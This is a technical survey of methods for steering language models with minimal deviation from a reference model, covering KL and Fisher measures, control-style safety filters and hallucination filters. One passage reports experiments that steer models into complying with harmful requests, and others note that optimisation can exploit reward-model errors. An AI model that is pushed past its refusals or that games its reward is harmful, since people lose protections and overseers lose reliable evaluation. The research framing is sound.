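# Steering language models with the least change: methods, measures of deviation and hidden costs

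## What it means to change a model's output as little as possible

Steering a language model means deliberately changing its output, for instance to make its text less toxic or to ensure that its code compiles. People who do this often also promise that the output will otherwise stay as close as possible to what the model would have produced without steering. The unsteered model is the reference model, and the gap between the two models is the deviation. Least-change steering tries to meet the goal with the smallest deviation.

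"Changing a model's output as little as possible" has no definite meaning until we specify which quantity should be small. Several quantities are possible because a change can enter text generation at several points, and it can look small at one point and large at another.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its input, called the prefix, is the prompt and the text generated so far. Each layer of the network computes a vector of numbers, called the hidden state or activation, for each token position. A final linear map turns the last hidden state into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. With a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of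 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If h is the last hidden state and W and b are the fixed numbers of the final map, the next-token probabilities are softmax(Wh + b).

A decoding rule then picks one token, the program appends it to the prefix, and the computation repeats until the rule picks a special end token. The rule may sample from the model's probabilities unchanged or trim them first. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) explains two ways of trimming. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. These settings are part of the default behaviour from which one measures deviation, so *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for steering methods, defines its reference as the output distribution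 of the base model together with its decoding procedure. Someone who adds a steering vector and also changes the sampling settings therefore makes two changes relative to that reference.

The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Deviation can therefore refer to a change in a single next-token choice (token-level) or in complete outputs (sequence-level). A small token-level deviation can lead to a large sequence-level one, because changing an early token changes the context for every later token.

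### Four places to intervene

One way to steer a model is to change its hidden state while leaving its weights fixed. A common method is to run the model on contrasting prompts, take the difference between the resulting activations, and add a scaled copy of that difference to the activations while the model generates text.

*Logit-level* methods, such as the one in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), act one step later. They change the token probabilities by raising or lowering the scores of candidate tokens before sampling. A stricter version forbids some tokens altogether.

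A program can also select among finished outputs without changing how the model generates them. The reference model produces several complete answers and the program returns the best one, or discards answers until one passes a test. Every answer still comes from the reference model, but users receive a different mix of answers than the model would give without selection.

Finally, one can train the model towards the goal, which changes its weights and so affects every later use of it. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) divides the field slightly differently, into changes to weights, activations and inputs. Changing the inputs is ordinary prompting, which many experiments use as the baseline.

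These boundaries are somewhat blurred. *Why Steering Works* (2026) writes weight updates and steering vectors in one common form. If a layer computes Wh + b, adding a fixed vector to its output is the same as changing b. In this sense, a steering vector is a very small weight edit that the user can switch off.

The methods share no internal measure of change. Nobody can usefully compare the length of a vector in a hidden state with the number of answers that a program discarded. Cai and colleagues point out that every intervention, however it works internally, induces a probability distribution over outputs, and that these distributions can be compared. Here, P is the reference model's distribution and Q is the steered model's.

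### The problem in words and symbols

The hard form of the least-change problem treats the goal as a condition that Q has to meet:

minimise D(Q, P) over all Q that satisfy the constraint,

where D is some measure of deviation. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, posed the problem this way for language models. In their running example every output must be about sports, and half of all outputs must mention a female character. The sports condition applies to each text separately. The other one applies only to the collection, and no single text can violate it. For constraints of this kind, which fix the average value of some feature of the text, exactly one distribution is closest to P, provided that any distribution meets the constraints at all.

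The soft form gives each output y a reward R(y) and puts a price on deviation:

maximise (average of R under Q) − λ · D(Q, P).

The positive number λ is the penalty weight. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this version, as does much of the work on training models from human feedback. Cai and colleagues use a third version, which maximises the target behaviour while keeping the loss on the original task below a set limit.

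The usual choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(Q||P) = Σ Q(y) · ln( Q(y) / P(y) ),

with the sum running over all outputs y. It is the average, over outputs drawn from Q, of the logarithm of how much more probable Q makes them than P does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when Q and P are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose that the prefix is "The soup was" and that only three tokens can follow. The goal is to avoid "awful".

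| Next token | Reference P | Drop "awful", rescale the rest | Always "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.60 | 0.667 | 1 |
| cold | 0.30 | 0.333 | 0 |
| awful | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| KL(Q\|\|P) | 0 | 0.105 nats | 0.511 nats |

Both steered distributions fully meet the goal. The second has almost five times the divergence because it also removes "cold", which the goal did not require. Dropping "awful" and rescaling the rest gives a divergence of 0.105 nats, the lowest possible for any distribution that avoids the token, so this method solves the hard form here. Reversing the arguments to KL(P||Q) makes the divergence infinite for both columns, since P gives some probability to a token that Q rules out.

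In the soft form of the same example, "good" and "cold" get a reward of 1 and "awful" gets 0. With λ = 1, the best Q (a reweighted version of P, called the tilted distribution) still gives "awful" a probability of about 0.04. With λ = 0.2, this falls to about 0.0007. It never reaches zero at any positive λ, because removing the last bit of probability always adds more to the penalty for deviating from P than it adds to the reward. A hard constraint suits goals that allow no exceptions, such as valid syntax, but it may have no solution when the conditions conflict. The soft form always has a solution if the reward is bounded, but someone must choose λ and accept some failures.

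Both forms assume that Q can be any distribution, but real methods are more limited. Entesari and colleagues note that adding vectors to the hidden states of a frozen model can produce only a restricted family of distributions, which in general does not include the ideal one. A method that makes "the least change" therefore makes the smallest change it can, which may be much larger than the smallest possible.

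### Two older ideas, often confused

Control engineers have worked on a version of this problem for years, using a safety filter that sits between a controller and a machine and changes only the commands that fail a check. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lists the filter's parts: a monitor that checks each proposed command, a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, and a scheme for overriding commands that fail.

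A switching filter hands over to the fallback only when the system reaches the edge of the safe region. This is the least restrictive option in principle, but the commands can switch rapidly back and forth if the controller keeps pushing towards the edge. Other filters solve a small optimisation problem at every step and send the acceptable command closest to the proposed one, which gives smoother corrections. So even in engineering, "least" can mean either intervening as rarely as possible or changing the command as little as possible.

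Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, writes the closest-command version as a quadratic program that minimises half the squared distance between the sent command and the proposed one, subject to a safety condition called a barrier condition. The condition has to account for future states. A robot that approaches a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, so at 1.5 metres it has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the collision. Similarly, a language model's half-written program with five open brackets and three tokens left before the length limit contains no error yet, but may already be impossible to finish correctly.

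When no available command satisfies the condition, Derajić's filters permit a violation, called slack, and penalise it in the objective. This turns a hard constraint into a soft one. As in the soup example, a finite penalty generally leaves a small violation when the condition restricts the command, and the safety guarantee holds only while the slack is zero. A single problem can also include both kinds of constraint. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of adaptive cruise control, where the distance to the car ahead is a hard constraint and the driver's chosen speed is a soft one.

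Research on human movement uses a similar name for a different idea. In *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* (2002), Todorov and Jordan asked why people reach their goals reliably even though their movements rarely repeat in detail. They showed that an optimal controller corrects a deviation from its average path only when the deviation interferes with the task. Correcting a harmless deviation wastes effort and can add error, because noise in the motor system grows with the size of the control signal. In one of their simulations, two points start 20 centimetres apart and have to stop at the same place, which can be anywhere. The points always end up close together, but the meeting place varies a lot from trial to trial because the controller does not correct that variation.

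The minimal intervention principle does not really support least-change steering. A closest-command filter treats the proposed command as its default and penalises every departure from it. Todorov and Jordan's controller has no default. Its average path is just where it tends to go, and drifting off that path is not penalised as long as the task succeeds. KL-penalised steering is like the filter, with the reference model's output as the default. Suppose the goal is only to avoid "awful", and both remaining words are fine. If the steered model starts to produce "cold" far more often than the reference model did, the KL penalty increases, although the shift would not count under the minimal intervention principle.

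Todorov and Jordan also give a geometric argument that a controller which must follow a prescribed path as well as do its task will generally do the task worse, because the terms added to its objective compete with the original one. Applied to text, this means that keeping a model close to a reference model will generally make it worse at the stated goal, so closeness is justified only if it protects something that the goal leaves out.

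### Why stay close at all

The stated goal usually leaves out most of what makes a text good. A score for "not toxic", for example, doesn't measure grammar or relevance. Khalifa and colleagues report that when researchers optimised language models for such scores, the average reward rose but coherence and fluency fell, which was commonly attributed to the models moving too far from where they started. Open-ended writing has no correct answers to compare with, so researchers used the pretrained model as the standard for fluency, and from 2017 on they added KL penalties to keep their models near it. Closeness to the pretrained model is easier to compute than quality, but it is only a proxy and has not always been enough. Khalifa and colleagues cite one earlier system that needed reranking and early stopping as well as the KL penalty to produce coherent text.

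A second reason to limit the change is that the reward may be wrong. Automatic evaluators make errors, and the harder one optimises against an evaluator, the more likely the result is to exploit them. For example, a toxicity classifier may give a perfect score to an answer that is polite but empty. Entesari and colleagues say this problem worsens oversteering, their term for pushing hidden states so far from their natural range that the text degrades. Limiting deviation restricts how far optimisation can move the output into regions where the reward is unreliable, though it does not correct the reward.

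The effects of small changes are also easier to predict. Cai and colleagues prove that if a model's scores vary smoothly with its hidden state, the effect of a steering vector is proportional to the vector's size, up to an error that grows at most with the square of that size. Doubling a small vector roughly doubles its effect but quadruples the bound on the error, so extrapolating from weak settings becomes less reliable as the steering gets stronger. Ostermann and colleagues add two practical criteria for any adaptation method: specificity, meaning little spillover into unrelated behaviour, and reversibility, meaning that the user can undo the change. Steering is reversible almost by construction, but users have to measure how specific it is.

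All of these reasons depend on the reference model being worth preserving. If it is biased or wrong, staying close to it preserves its faults as well as its fluency. Khalifa and colleagues want half of the outputs to mention a female character because a pretrained model's default proportion may be one that nobody would choose.

To judge a claim of least change, we therefore need to know how the change was measured and what it made worse. The measure matters even in the simplest case. With the logits 2, 1 and 0 again, adding 1 to each is a change of length 1.73 and leaves every probability the same. Adding 1.73 to the last logit alone is a change of the same length, but it raises that token's probability from 0.09 to 0.36. Entesari and colleagues make the same point about hidden states, where vectors of equal length can have very different effects on the output.

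An intervention can achieve its intended change and still make the model worse at related tasks. Cai and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters, on deciding whether to call a tool, ask for missing information or decline. One steering method scored 42.0 per cent on the first decision, slightly higher than plain prompting at 40.5 per cent. But on the follow-up turn, where the model had to use that decision, steering scored 16.25 per cent and prompting 24.5 per cent.

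## Choosing how to measure deviation in text

We can measure deviation in the hidden state, the next-token probabilities, whole outputs or the meaning of those outputs. Measuring close to the intervention takes little compute but gives little information about the text people will read. Measuring meaning comes closest to what readers care about but is the hardest to do reliably.

### The size of the push

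The simplest measure is the Euclidean length of the push, the vector u that an intervention adds to a hidden state. Computing it needs no extra run of the model. If the push is added to the last hidden state, a short enough push also guarantees a small change in the output. Entesari and colleagues prove that the next-token KL divergence is at most half the squared length of Wu, the vector of changes to the logits. But a long push may also leave the output unchanged, so a limit on length can rule out harmless pushes along with damaging ones.

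*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaces plain length with a weighted one. The weights come from Σ, the second-moment matrix (a covariance matrix computed without subtracting the mean) of hidden states from a sample of ordinary text. The paper defines the collateral damage of moving from state h to state x as (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), so a move of a given length does the most damage along directions in which ordinary hidden states have large components. Its method, COAST, searches for the state with the least damage among those that have the same length as h and a chosen degree of alignment with the target direction. If all directions had equal weight, the result would be a plain rotation towards the target, a method called Slerp.

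They steered four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests, and measured the effect on accuracy on six short benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-14B, collateral damage and accuracy had a correlation below −0.9 on every benchmark. This is weaker evidence for the weighting than it seems, because the push's unweighted length might correlate just as well. Each data point is a steering method at some strength, and stronger steering increases almost any measure of the push while lowering accuracy.

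Comparing COAST with Slerp tests the weighting more directly, and the differences are small. Averaged over steering strengths, COAST's success rate ranged from 0.7 percentage points below Slerp's to 2.1 points above it, depending on the model. Its accuracy ranged from 0.25 points below Slerp's to 0.33 points above it.

Weighting by Σ also has a conceptual problem, because Σ describes how hidden states vary, not how later layers use them. Hidden states can vary a lot along a direction that hardly affects the next token. Someone who mainly wants to keep hidden states within their natural range would need roughly the opposite weighting, with the largest penalties for directions in which ordinary states barely vary.

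### Weighting the push by its effect on the output

We can instead derive the weights from the output probabilities. Suppose that steering adds δᵢ to the logit of token i. The softmax then gives Qᵢ = Pᵢ · exp(δᵢ) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(δ) under P. Taking the logarithm of Qᵢ/Pᵢ and averaging under Q gives an exact formula:

KL(Q||P) = (average of δ under Q) − ln(average of exp(δ) under P).

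Let m and v be the mean and variance of δ under the reference probabilities. Steering shifts probability towards tokens with a larger δ, so for small changes the average of δ under Q is about m + v. The logarithm is about m + v/2. Subtracting one from the other leaves

KL(Q||P) ≈ v/2.

A small push therefore produces a deviation of about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its reference probability. Adding the same number to every logit produces no variance and so no deviation. If the push u is added to the last hidden state, the logit changes are δ = Wu and their variance is uᵀFu, where F = Wᵀ(diag(P) − PPᵀ)W is the Fisher matrix. The matrix diag(P) has the reference probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

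With only two possible tokens, adding 1 to the logit of one of them gives a variance of p(1 − p), where p is that token's reference probability. The estimated deviation is 0.125 nats at 50/50 odds and about 0.005 nats at 99/1, so the same change to the logit causes about 25 times as much deviation when the two tokens are equally likely.

| Reference probability of the raised token | Probability after steering | Estimate, v/2 | Exact KL(Q\|\|P) |
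|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.731 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.0097 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.005 | 0.0026 |

In the last two rows, the approximation gives the same value for raising the unlikely token as for raising the likely one. With a logit change as large as 1, it is wrong by a factor of about two in both cases.

Most steering happens at earlier layers, where the effect of a push also depends on the layers that follow. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this with the Jacobian J, a matrix that describes how a small change at the chosen layer alters the last hidden state. The Fisher matrix for that layer is G = JᵀFJ. Of the pushes that raise a concept's score by a required amount, the one with the lowest estimated KL is proportional to G⁻¹q, where q is the direction in which the score rises fastest.

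Suppose a unit step along either of two perpendicular directions raises the score by 1, but produces a KL divergence of 0.5 nats along the first and 4.5 nats along the second. To raise the score by 1, a Euclidean method takes half a step along each, which produces a divergence of 1.25 nats. The Fisher solution takes 0.9 of a step along the first and 0.1 along the second, which produces only 0.45 nats.

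In real models, steps of equal length in different directions cause very different amounts of deviation. Using Euclidean length is equivalent to replacing G with a multiple of the identity matrix. In GPT-2 Small, even the best such replacement had a relative error above 97 per cent at every layer tested.

Wang and colleagues tested FishBack on three verb changes, such as "run" to "runs", in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They steered each context until the changed verb forms had a set share of the probability, and measured the KL divergence among all unrelated tokens. On GPT-2 Small, median off-target KL was 1.4 to 6.5 times higher for five existing steering methods than for FishBack. Some of that gap comes from other differences between the methods, so they also ran FishBack with the identity matrix in place of G. This raised off-target KL by a median factor of 1.3 on GPT-2 Small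 and, at early and middle layers, by 1.8 on Llama and 2.5 on Qwen. The difference was not significant at the deepest layers they tested in the two larger models.

These experiments measure single next-token choices, using a score close to the quantity that the method minimises, so they do not show that longer texts come out better. A further test on small synthetic models examined the approximation itself. The typical push was 82 to 1,183 times larger than the radius within which the theory guarantees the quadratic formula, yet its direction almost exactly matched the true optimum. The Fisher measure can therefore be a good guide to which way to push even where it is a poor estimate of how much deviation the push will cause.

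### The two directions of KL

Anyone who can run both models can compute the next-token KL exactly, but must choose a direction. KL(Q||P) averages over what the steered model Q writes, so it heavily penalises text that the reference model P would almost never produce. It penalises omissions much less. If Q drops half of P's probability and rescales the rest, KL(Q||P) is only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

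KL(P||Q) averages over what the reference model writes. As in the soup example, it becomes infinite if steering rules out a possible token, but it is not very sensitive to new output. Moving 5 per cent of the probability to nonsense that the reference model would practically never write increases it by only 0.05 nats. KL(Q||P) is therefore better for detecting strange new output, and KL(P||Q) for detecting the loss of normal output.

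Work on training from human feedback mostly uses KL(Q||P), called "reverse KL". Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, note that it tends to favour a few likely outputs, which reduces diversity. For very small changes, the order of P and Q hardly matters, because v/2 approximates both divergences. FishBack starts from KL(P||Q) and Entesari and colleagues from KL(Q||P), but both arrive at the same Fisher matrix.

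The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the choice of KL direction by averaging the KL divergences from P and from Q to their midpoint. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study of how training changes token probabilities, the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba preferred it because it is symmetric, never exceeds ln 2 and stays finite after top-p trimming. The upper limit makes it poor at separating large changes. Forcing a token with a reference probability of 0.02 gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.64 nats, and forcing a one-in-a-million token gives 0.69. The corresponding KL(Q||P) values are 3.9 and 13.8 nats.

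### From single tokens to whole outputs

The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Averaging that sum under Q gives the chain rule for sequence-level KL:

KL(Q||P) = Σₜ (average, over prefixes written by Q, of the KL divergence for token t).

To estimate the sequence-level KL, we sample outputs from the steered model, compute the token-level KL at every position and add up the results. The total generally grows with length. For example, a steady 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens.

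The prefixes have to come from the steered model because steering changes which prefixes occur. Suppose the reference model starts its answer with "Yes" 99 per cent of the time and "No" 1 per cent of the time, while the steered model starts with each word half of the time. After "Yes" the models behave identically, and after "No" they differ by 2 nats. The first token contributes 1.61 nats and the later tokens contribute 0.5 × 2 = 1 nat, so the total is 2.61 nats. If we measured on prefixes written by the reference model, the later tokens would contribute only 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 nats and the total would be 1.63 nats.

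This shortcut misses most of what happens after "No", where steering has its largest effect. It can also overestimate the deviation if the models disagree mainly after prefixes that steering has made rare. But it lets one reuse a single set of reference texts for every steering method.

Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, extend the use of fixed texts by scoring existing prompt–response pairs under each model, without generating anything. If the models are close enough to the distribution that produced the pairs, the KL divergence between two models is about half the variance of the logarithm of their probability ratio. This is the same formula as for small logit changes, applied to complete responses. Scoring takes little enough compute that they used it to map 552 language models. But because the responses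 are fixed, the method cannot detect a new kind of answer that only the steered model gives.

### An experiment with different penalties

Entesari and colleagues compared several measures as penalties within one steering procedure. Their version, Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization (MISVO), uses the Fisher measure. For each prompt, MISVO learns a separate steering vector for every token position and adds it to the last hidden state.

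MISVO starts without any push. In each round, it samples a batch of answers, typically 16, and scores them with the reward. It then adjusts the pushes to make the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely, while subtracting a multiple of Fu, the gradient of the Fisher penalty. The Fisher matrices come from the first, unsteered batch and stay fixed. After 16 rounds, MISVO returns the best of the 256 answers it has generated.

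Penalising sequence-level KL directly is harder because it requires estimating each push's effect on later tokens from random samples, and the estimate can be very noisy. The Fisher penalty leaves this effect out and uses reference prefixes. Entesari and colleagues prove that, for outputs of a fixed maximum length, the resulting error in the gradient shrinks with the square of the push size. The penalty is therefore accurate for small pushes, but the proof doesn't guarantee accuracy for large ones.

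They tested MISVO on 500 open-ended prompts with four models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, and on 120 programming problems with the three smaller models. They compared it with best-of-n and with AISP, another method that searches for pushes to the last hidden state, and gave all three the same number of samples. MISVO had the highest average reward in six of the seven comparisons, including a tie with best-of-n on programming with Llama-3-8B. The gains were modest. With Phi-4, the largest model, the average reward on open-ended prompts was 10.25 for MISVO, 10.00 for AISP and 9.81 for best-of-n. MISVO's diversity and coherence scores were close to those of best-of-n, although the diversity score only detects repeated phrases within an answer.

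To measure deviation, they ran a separate test on 100 prompts with LFM2.5-1.2B, a model with 1.2 billion parameters:

| Method | Reward of best answer | Length of push | KL on reference prefixes (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO (Fisher penalty) | 9.60 | 339.9 | 47.5 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,631.7 | 303.9 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 474.6 | 162.2 |
| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459.3 | 120.1 |
| Euclidean penalty | 8.39 | 48.3 | 0.92 |
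| Best-of-n, 256 samples | 8.89 | – | – |

Judged by deviation alone, the Euclidean penalty would clearly be the best of the steering methods, with a KL of just 0.92 nats, but its reward was lower than that of best-of-n, which does no steering. This is odd, because the best of 256 answers from an almost unsteered model should score about as well as best-of-256, and the paper does not explain the gap. The paper reports only one configuration of each penalty, so a weaker Euclidean penalty might have given a better balance between reward and deviation.

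The direct KL penalty measures deviation more faithfully than its approximation, but optimising it gave worse results, with a lower reward and two and a half times the KL. Noise in the gradient is a plausible reason, though Entesari and colleagues did not establish the cause. In a second test, on 500 prompts with one random seed, the direct KL penalty again gave a lower reward. Reward was 9.26 with the fixed Fisher matrices, 8.92 with matrices recomputed from the current steered model, and 8.35 with the direct KL penalty.

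MISVO is "minimally invasive" only compared with the other steering methods that raised the reward. If 47.5 nats were its sequence-level KL, a typical steered answer would be more than 10²⁰ times as probable under the steered model as under the reference model. Best-of-n applies no push to measure, but its sequence-level KL with 256 samples is at most about 4.6 nats.

The reward column describes the best answer found during the whole search, while the KL column describes the steered model at the end of it. The same reward model guided the search and scored the results, so some of the gain may come from exploiting its errors. On this language model, MISVO took about twice as long as best-of-n and used nearly three times the memory.

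### When a few tokens carry the change

Another option is to count the tokens that steering changes. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compares chat models with their base models this way. For each token in the chat model's output, it checks where the base model ranks that token. The token counts as unshifted if it ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) measured changes in rank alongside KL and found few rank changes in models trained by reinforcement learning, but many in models fine-tuned on example answers.

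A model's behaviour can change a lot even when its next-token probabilities change at few positions. The Qwen Pilot Team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained with reinforcement learning to solve mathematical problems. On competition problems from AIME 2024, the base model's next-token probabilities were almost identical to those of the DAPO version at more than 83 per cent of positions, and to those of the SimpleRL version at more than 98 per cent.

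The team then let the base model write the answers but used the trained model's token at positions where the two diverged strongly. With SimpleRL, replacing about 38 tokens per answer, or 4 per cent, raised accuracy from 8 per cent to the trained model's level of about 25 per cent. In the opposite test, about 29 tokens from the base model were enough to bring the trained model back to 8 per cent. DAPO, which reached about 45 per cent, needed 280 replacements to recover its gains and 173 to erase them. Most of the base model's substituted tokens were plausible continuations, and *Sparse but Critical* notes that even choices a human would consider interchangeable can change the reasoning that follows.

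In a related experiment, models picked up a tendency unrelated to the task they were trained on. Tang and Yen (*Imprinting*, 2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people in workplace scenarios and another to avoid it. They then trained smaller models on the two copies' correct answers to ordinary science questions. Those trained on the harm-avoiding copy's answers later avoided harm more often, by 28 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 23 for Granite-4.1-8B.

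The two copies would have chosen different next tokens at only about 2 per cent of positions, often on ordinary words such as "how". Leaving these positions out of training reduced the gap to 20 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.5 for Granite, whereas leaving out the same number of random positions did not consistently reduce it. The differences at these few positions explain more than half of the effect in one model but less than a third in the other.

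Both experiments involve training rather than steering at run time, but there is some similar evidence for steering vectors. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examined a vector that improved mathematical reasoning when added at the last layer, and found that it acted mainly on the first token, where it made "To" more likely. Simply starting the answer with "To" reproduced a substantial part of the improvement.

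An average KL per token can hide the most important changes when they occur at only a few positions among hundreds of unaffected ones. Anyone who reports an average should also report the highest values and read the text around those positions.

### KL does not measure meaning

High KL at one position does not show that the change there is important. Suppose the reference model follows "This mushroom is" with "not" 2 per cent of the time, and steering forces it to write "not". The KL at that position is −ln 0.02, or 3.9 nats. Thirty-nine small shifts in style of 0.1 nats each, such as a mild preference for contractions, add up to the same amount. The sequence-level KL therefore doesn't distinguish between reversing a safety warning and making the text slightly more informal.

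*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) looked for differences in behaviour between two models by finding the tokens with the highest KL relative to the models' uncertainty. The method found differences in formatting, such as single versus double dollar signs around formulas and headings versus bold type for lists of options, but it did not find more interesting differences in behaviour.

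A small enough sequence-level KL limits changes in meaning. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any set of outputs can change by at most √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats the limit is 10 percentage points, whether the set is "answers that recommend surgery" or "answers that contain a semicolon". At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, which rules out nothing. A 500-token answer reaches 2 nats with an average of 0.004 nats per token, so the guarantee is rarely useful for long outputs.

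### Measuring distance in meaning

Na and colleagues propose a distance that takes the meaning of tokens into account. In their example, a model is given a picture of a small cat, which the reference model would call a "cat". Switching to "kitten" is a smaller change than switching to "table", but KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence don't distinguish between the two. The Wasserstein distance does, because it multiplies each amount of probability moved by how far it moves, and takes the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. If "cat" is 0.2 units from "kitten" and 1 unit from "table", moving all the probability from "cat" to "kitten" gives a distance of 0.2, and moving it to "table" gives 1. When Na and colleagues used an approximation of this distance as the penalty in training from human feedback, the resulting models outperformed those trained with KL penalties.

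A distance based on how models represent tokens still compares individual tokens. It may place words such as "safe" and "unsafe" close together because they occur in similar contexts. It also cannot capture how a small word changes the meaning of a whole sentence.

We can compare complete answers by sampling many from each model and grouping those that mean the same thing. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a language model to form the groups, then computes the total variation distance between the two models' answers. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' shares, so changes in wording within a group don't affect it. If the reference model answers "yes" in 70 per cent of samples and "no" in 30 per cent, and the steered model is evenly split, the distance is 0.2.

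The result depends on how one forms the groups. Research on uncertainty in language models often uses two-way entailment, which groups two answers if each implies the other. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) also describes a graded alternative, which records how strongly answers are related and so can distinguish a partly different answer from an unrelated one. Comparing numerical representations of the answers requires no groups, but Oyama and colleagues point out that such comparisons vary with the random choice of samples and with the representation.

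Sampling also limits what these measures can detect. If the steered model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 100 samples will miss it about nine times out of ten. Two batches from the same unsteered model will also rarely have exactly the same shares, so the distance between them is the right baseline for judging a steered batch.

### Which measure to use

| Purpose | Suitable measure | Main precaution |
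|---|---|---|
| Compare strengths of one vector at one layer | Euclidean length | Do not compare different vectors or layers |
| Choose the direction of a push | Fisher-weighted size | Measure the actual KL afterwards |
| Find where steering changes the text | Token-level KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence | Look at the highest values as well as the average |
| Limit unusual new output | Sequence-level KL(Q\|\|P) | Use prefixes from the steered model |
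| Detect the loss of normal output | KL(P\|\|Q) on reference outputs | Expect infinite values if steering forbids tokens |
| Preserve claims, advice or decisions | Total variation between groups of answers with the same meaning | Test rare but serious answers separately |

The evidence for covariance weighting is too weak to recommend it over the Fisher measure when the latter is practical to compute. Token counts can show where to look, but they are not useful for ranking methods by how much they change behaviour.

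For most applications, it is sensible to use a Fisher or KL penalty while steering and to compare meanings afterwards. The penalty has to be fast enough to compute many times, but the final check can be slower and may include human readers. Anyone who publishes a KL figure should state its direction, the source of the prefixes and the length of the outputs, because changing any of these can change the figure even when the steering stays the same.

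## Correcting hidden states with a quadratic program

A fixed steering vector pushes every hidden state by the same amount, including states that were already acceptable. The closest-command filters that engineers use for robots avoid this, and several research groups have adapted them to language models. A barrier function gives each hidden state a score, which is negative if the state is unacceptable and at least zero otherwise. When the score is negative, solving a small optimisation problem gives the smallest push that makes the state acceptable.

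### The smallest push

Let h be the hidden state, u the push and s the barrier function. The program is

minimise ½‖u‖² subject to s(h + u) ≥ 0.

If the score is linear, this is a quadratic program with a one-line solution. A linear score has the same gradient g everywhere, so a push changes it by g·u, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Any push consists of a part along g and a part at right angles to g. The part at right angles adds length without changing the score, so the smallest push must be a multiple of g. Pushing by c·g raises the score by c‖g‖², and this rise has to equal the shortfall, −s(h). Therefore

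u = (−s(h) / ‖g‖²) · g when s(h) is negative, and u = 0 otherwise.

For the state (1, −2) and the gradient (3, 4), the score is 3 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −5. The squared length of the gradient is 25, so the push is 5/25 × (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1. The new state is (1.6, −1.2), and its score is 4.8 − 4.8 = 0. A state with a score of −10 would need a push twice as long, and a state with a score of +1 would need none.

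The solution depends on how we measure the push's length. If we minimise the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates, the best push is (0, 1.25), which leaves the first coordinate unchanged. With the Fisher-weighted length, the push points along G⁻¹g instead of g. Most published filters use the Euclidean length.

### A score taken from the model's own attention

*Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (Jana, Mittal and Singh, 2026) applies this formula to models that describe pictures and often mention objects that are not there. Its filter, BRACS, scores how strongly the current token attends to the image. In 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, about 28 per cent of the object words with the weakest image attention named something absent from the picture, compared with 9 to 12 per cent of those with stronger attention.

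Before the softmax, this attention score is a linear function of the hidden state, because the image stays the same while the model writes. BRACS therefore needs no training or search. At each of 16 layers, it compares the score with a threshold and, if the score is too low, makes the smallest change to the hidden state that raises the score to the threshold. The derivation leaves out the rescaling that Llama-type models apply to the hidden state just before attention, so the corrected score may miss the threshold slightly.

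When LLaVA's captions were generated by always taking the most probable next token, BRACS reduced the share that mentioned at least one object that was not in the image from 47.8 to 40.0 per cent. The captions mentioned 77.3 per cent of the objects that were in the images, compared with 78.9 per cent before, so the improvement did not come mainly from mentioning fewer objects. Accuracy barely changed on the hardest set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, rising from 83.57 to 83.67 per cent, even though Jana and colleagues had tuned the filter on that set. On open-ended questions about images, GPT-4o's ratings of the answers fell from 58.2 to 54.8 for LLaVA and from 65.5 to 62.8 for a second model, Qwen-VL-Chat.

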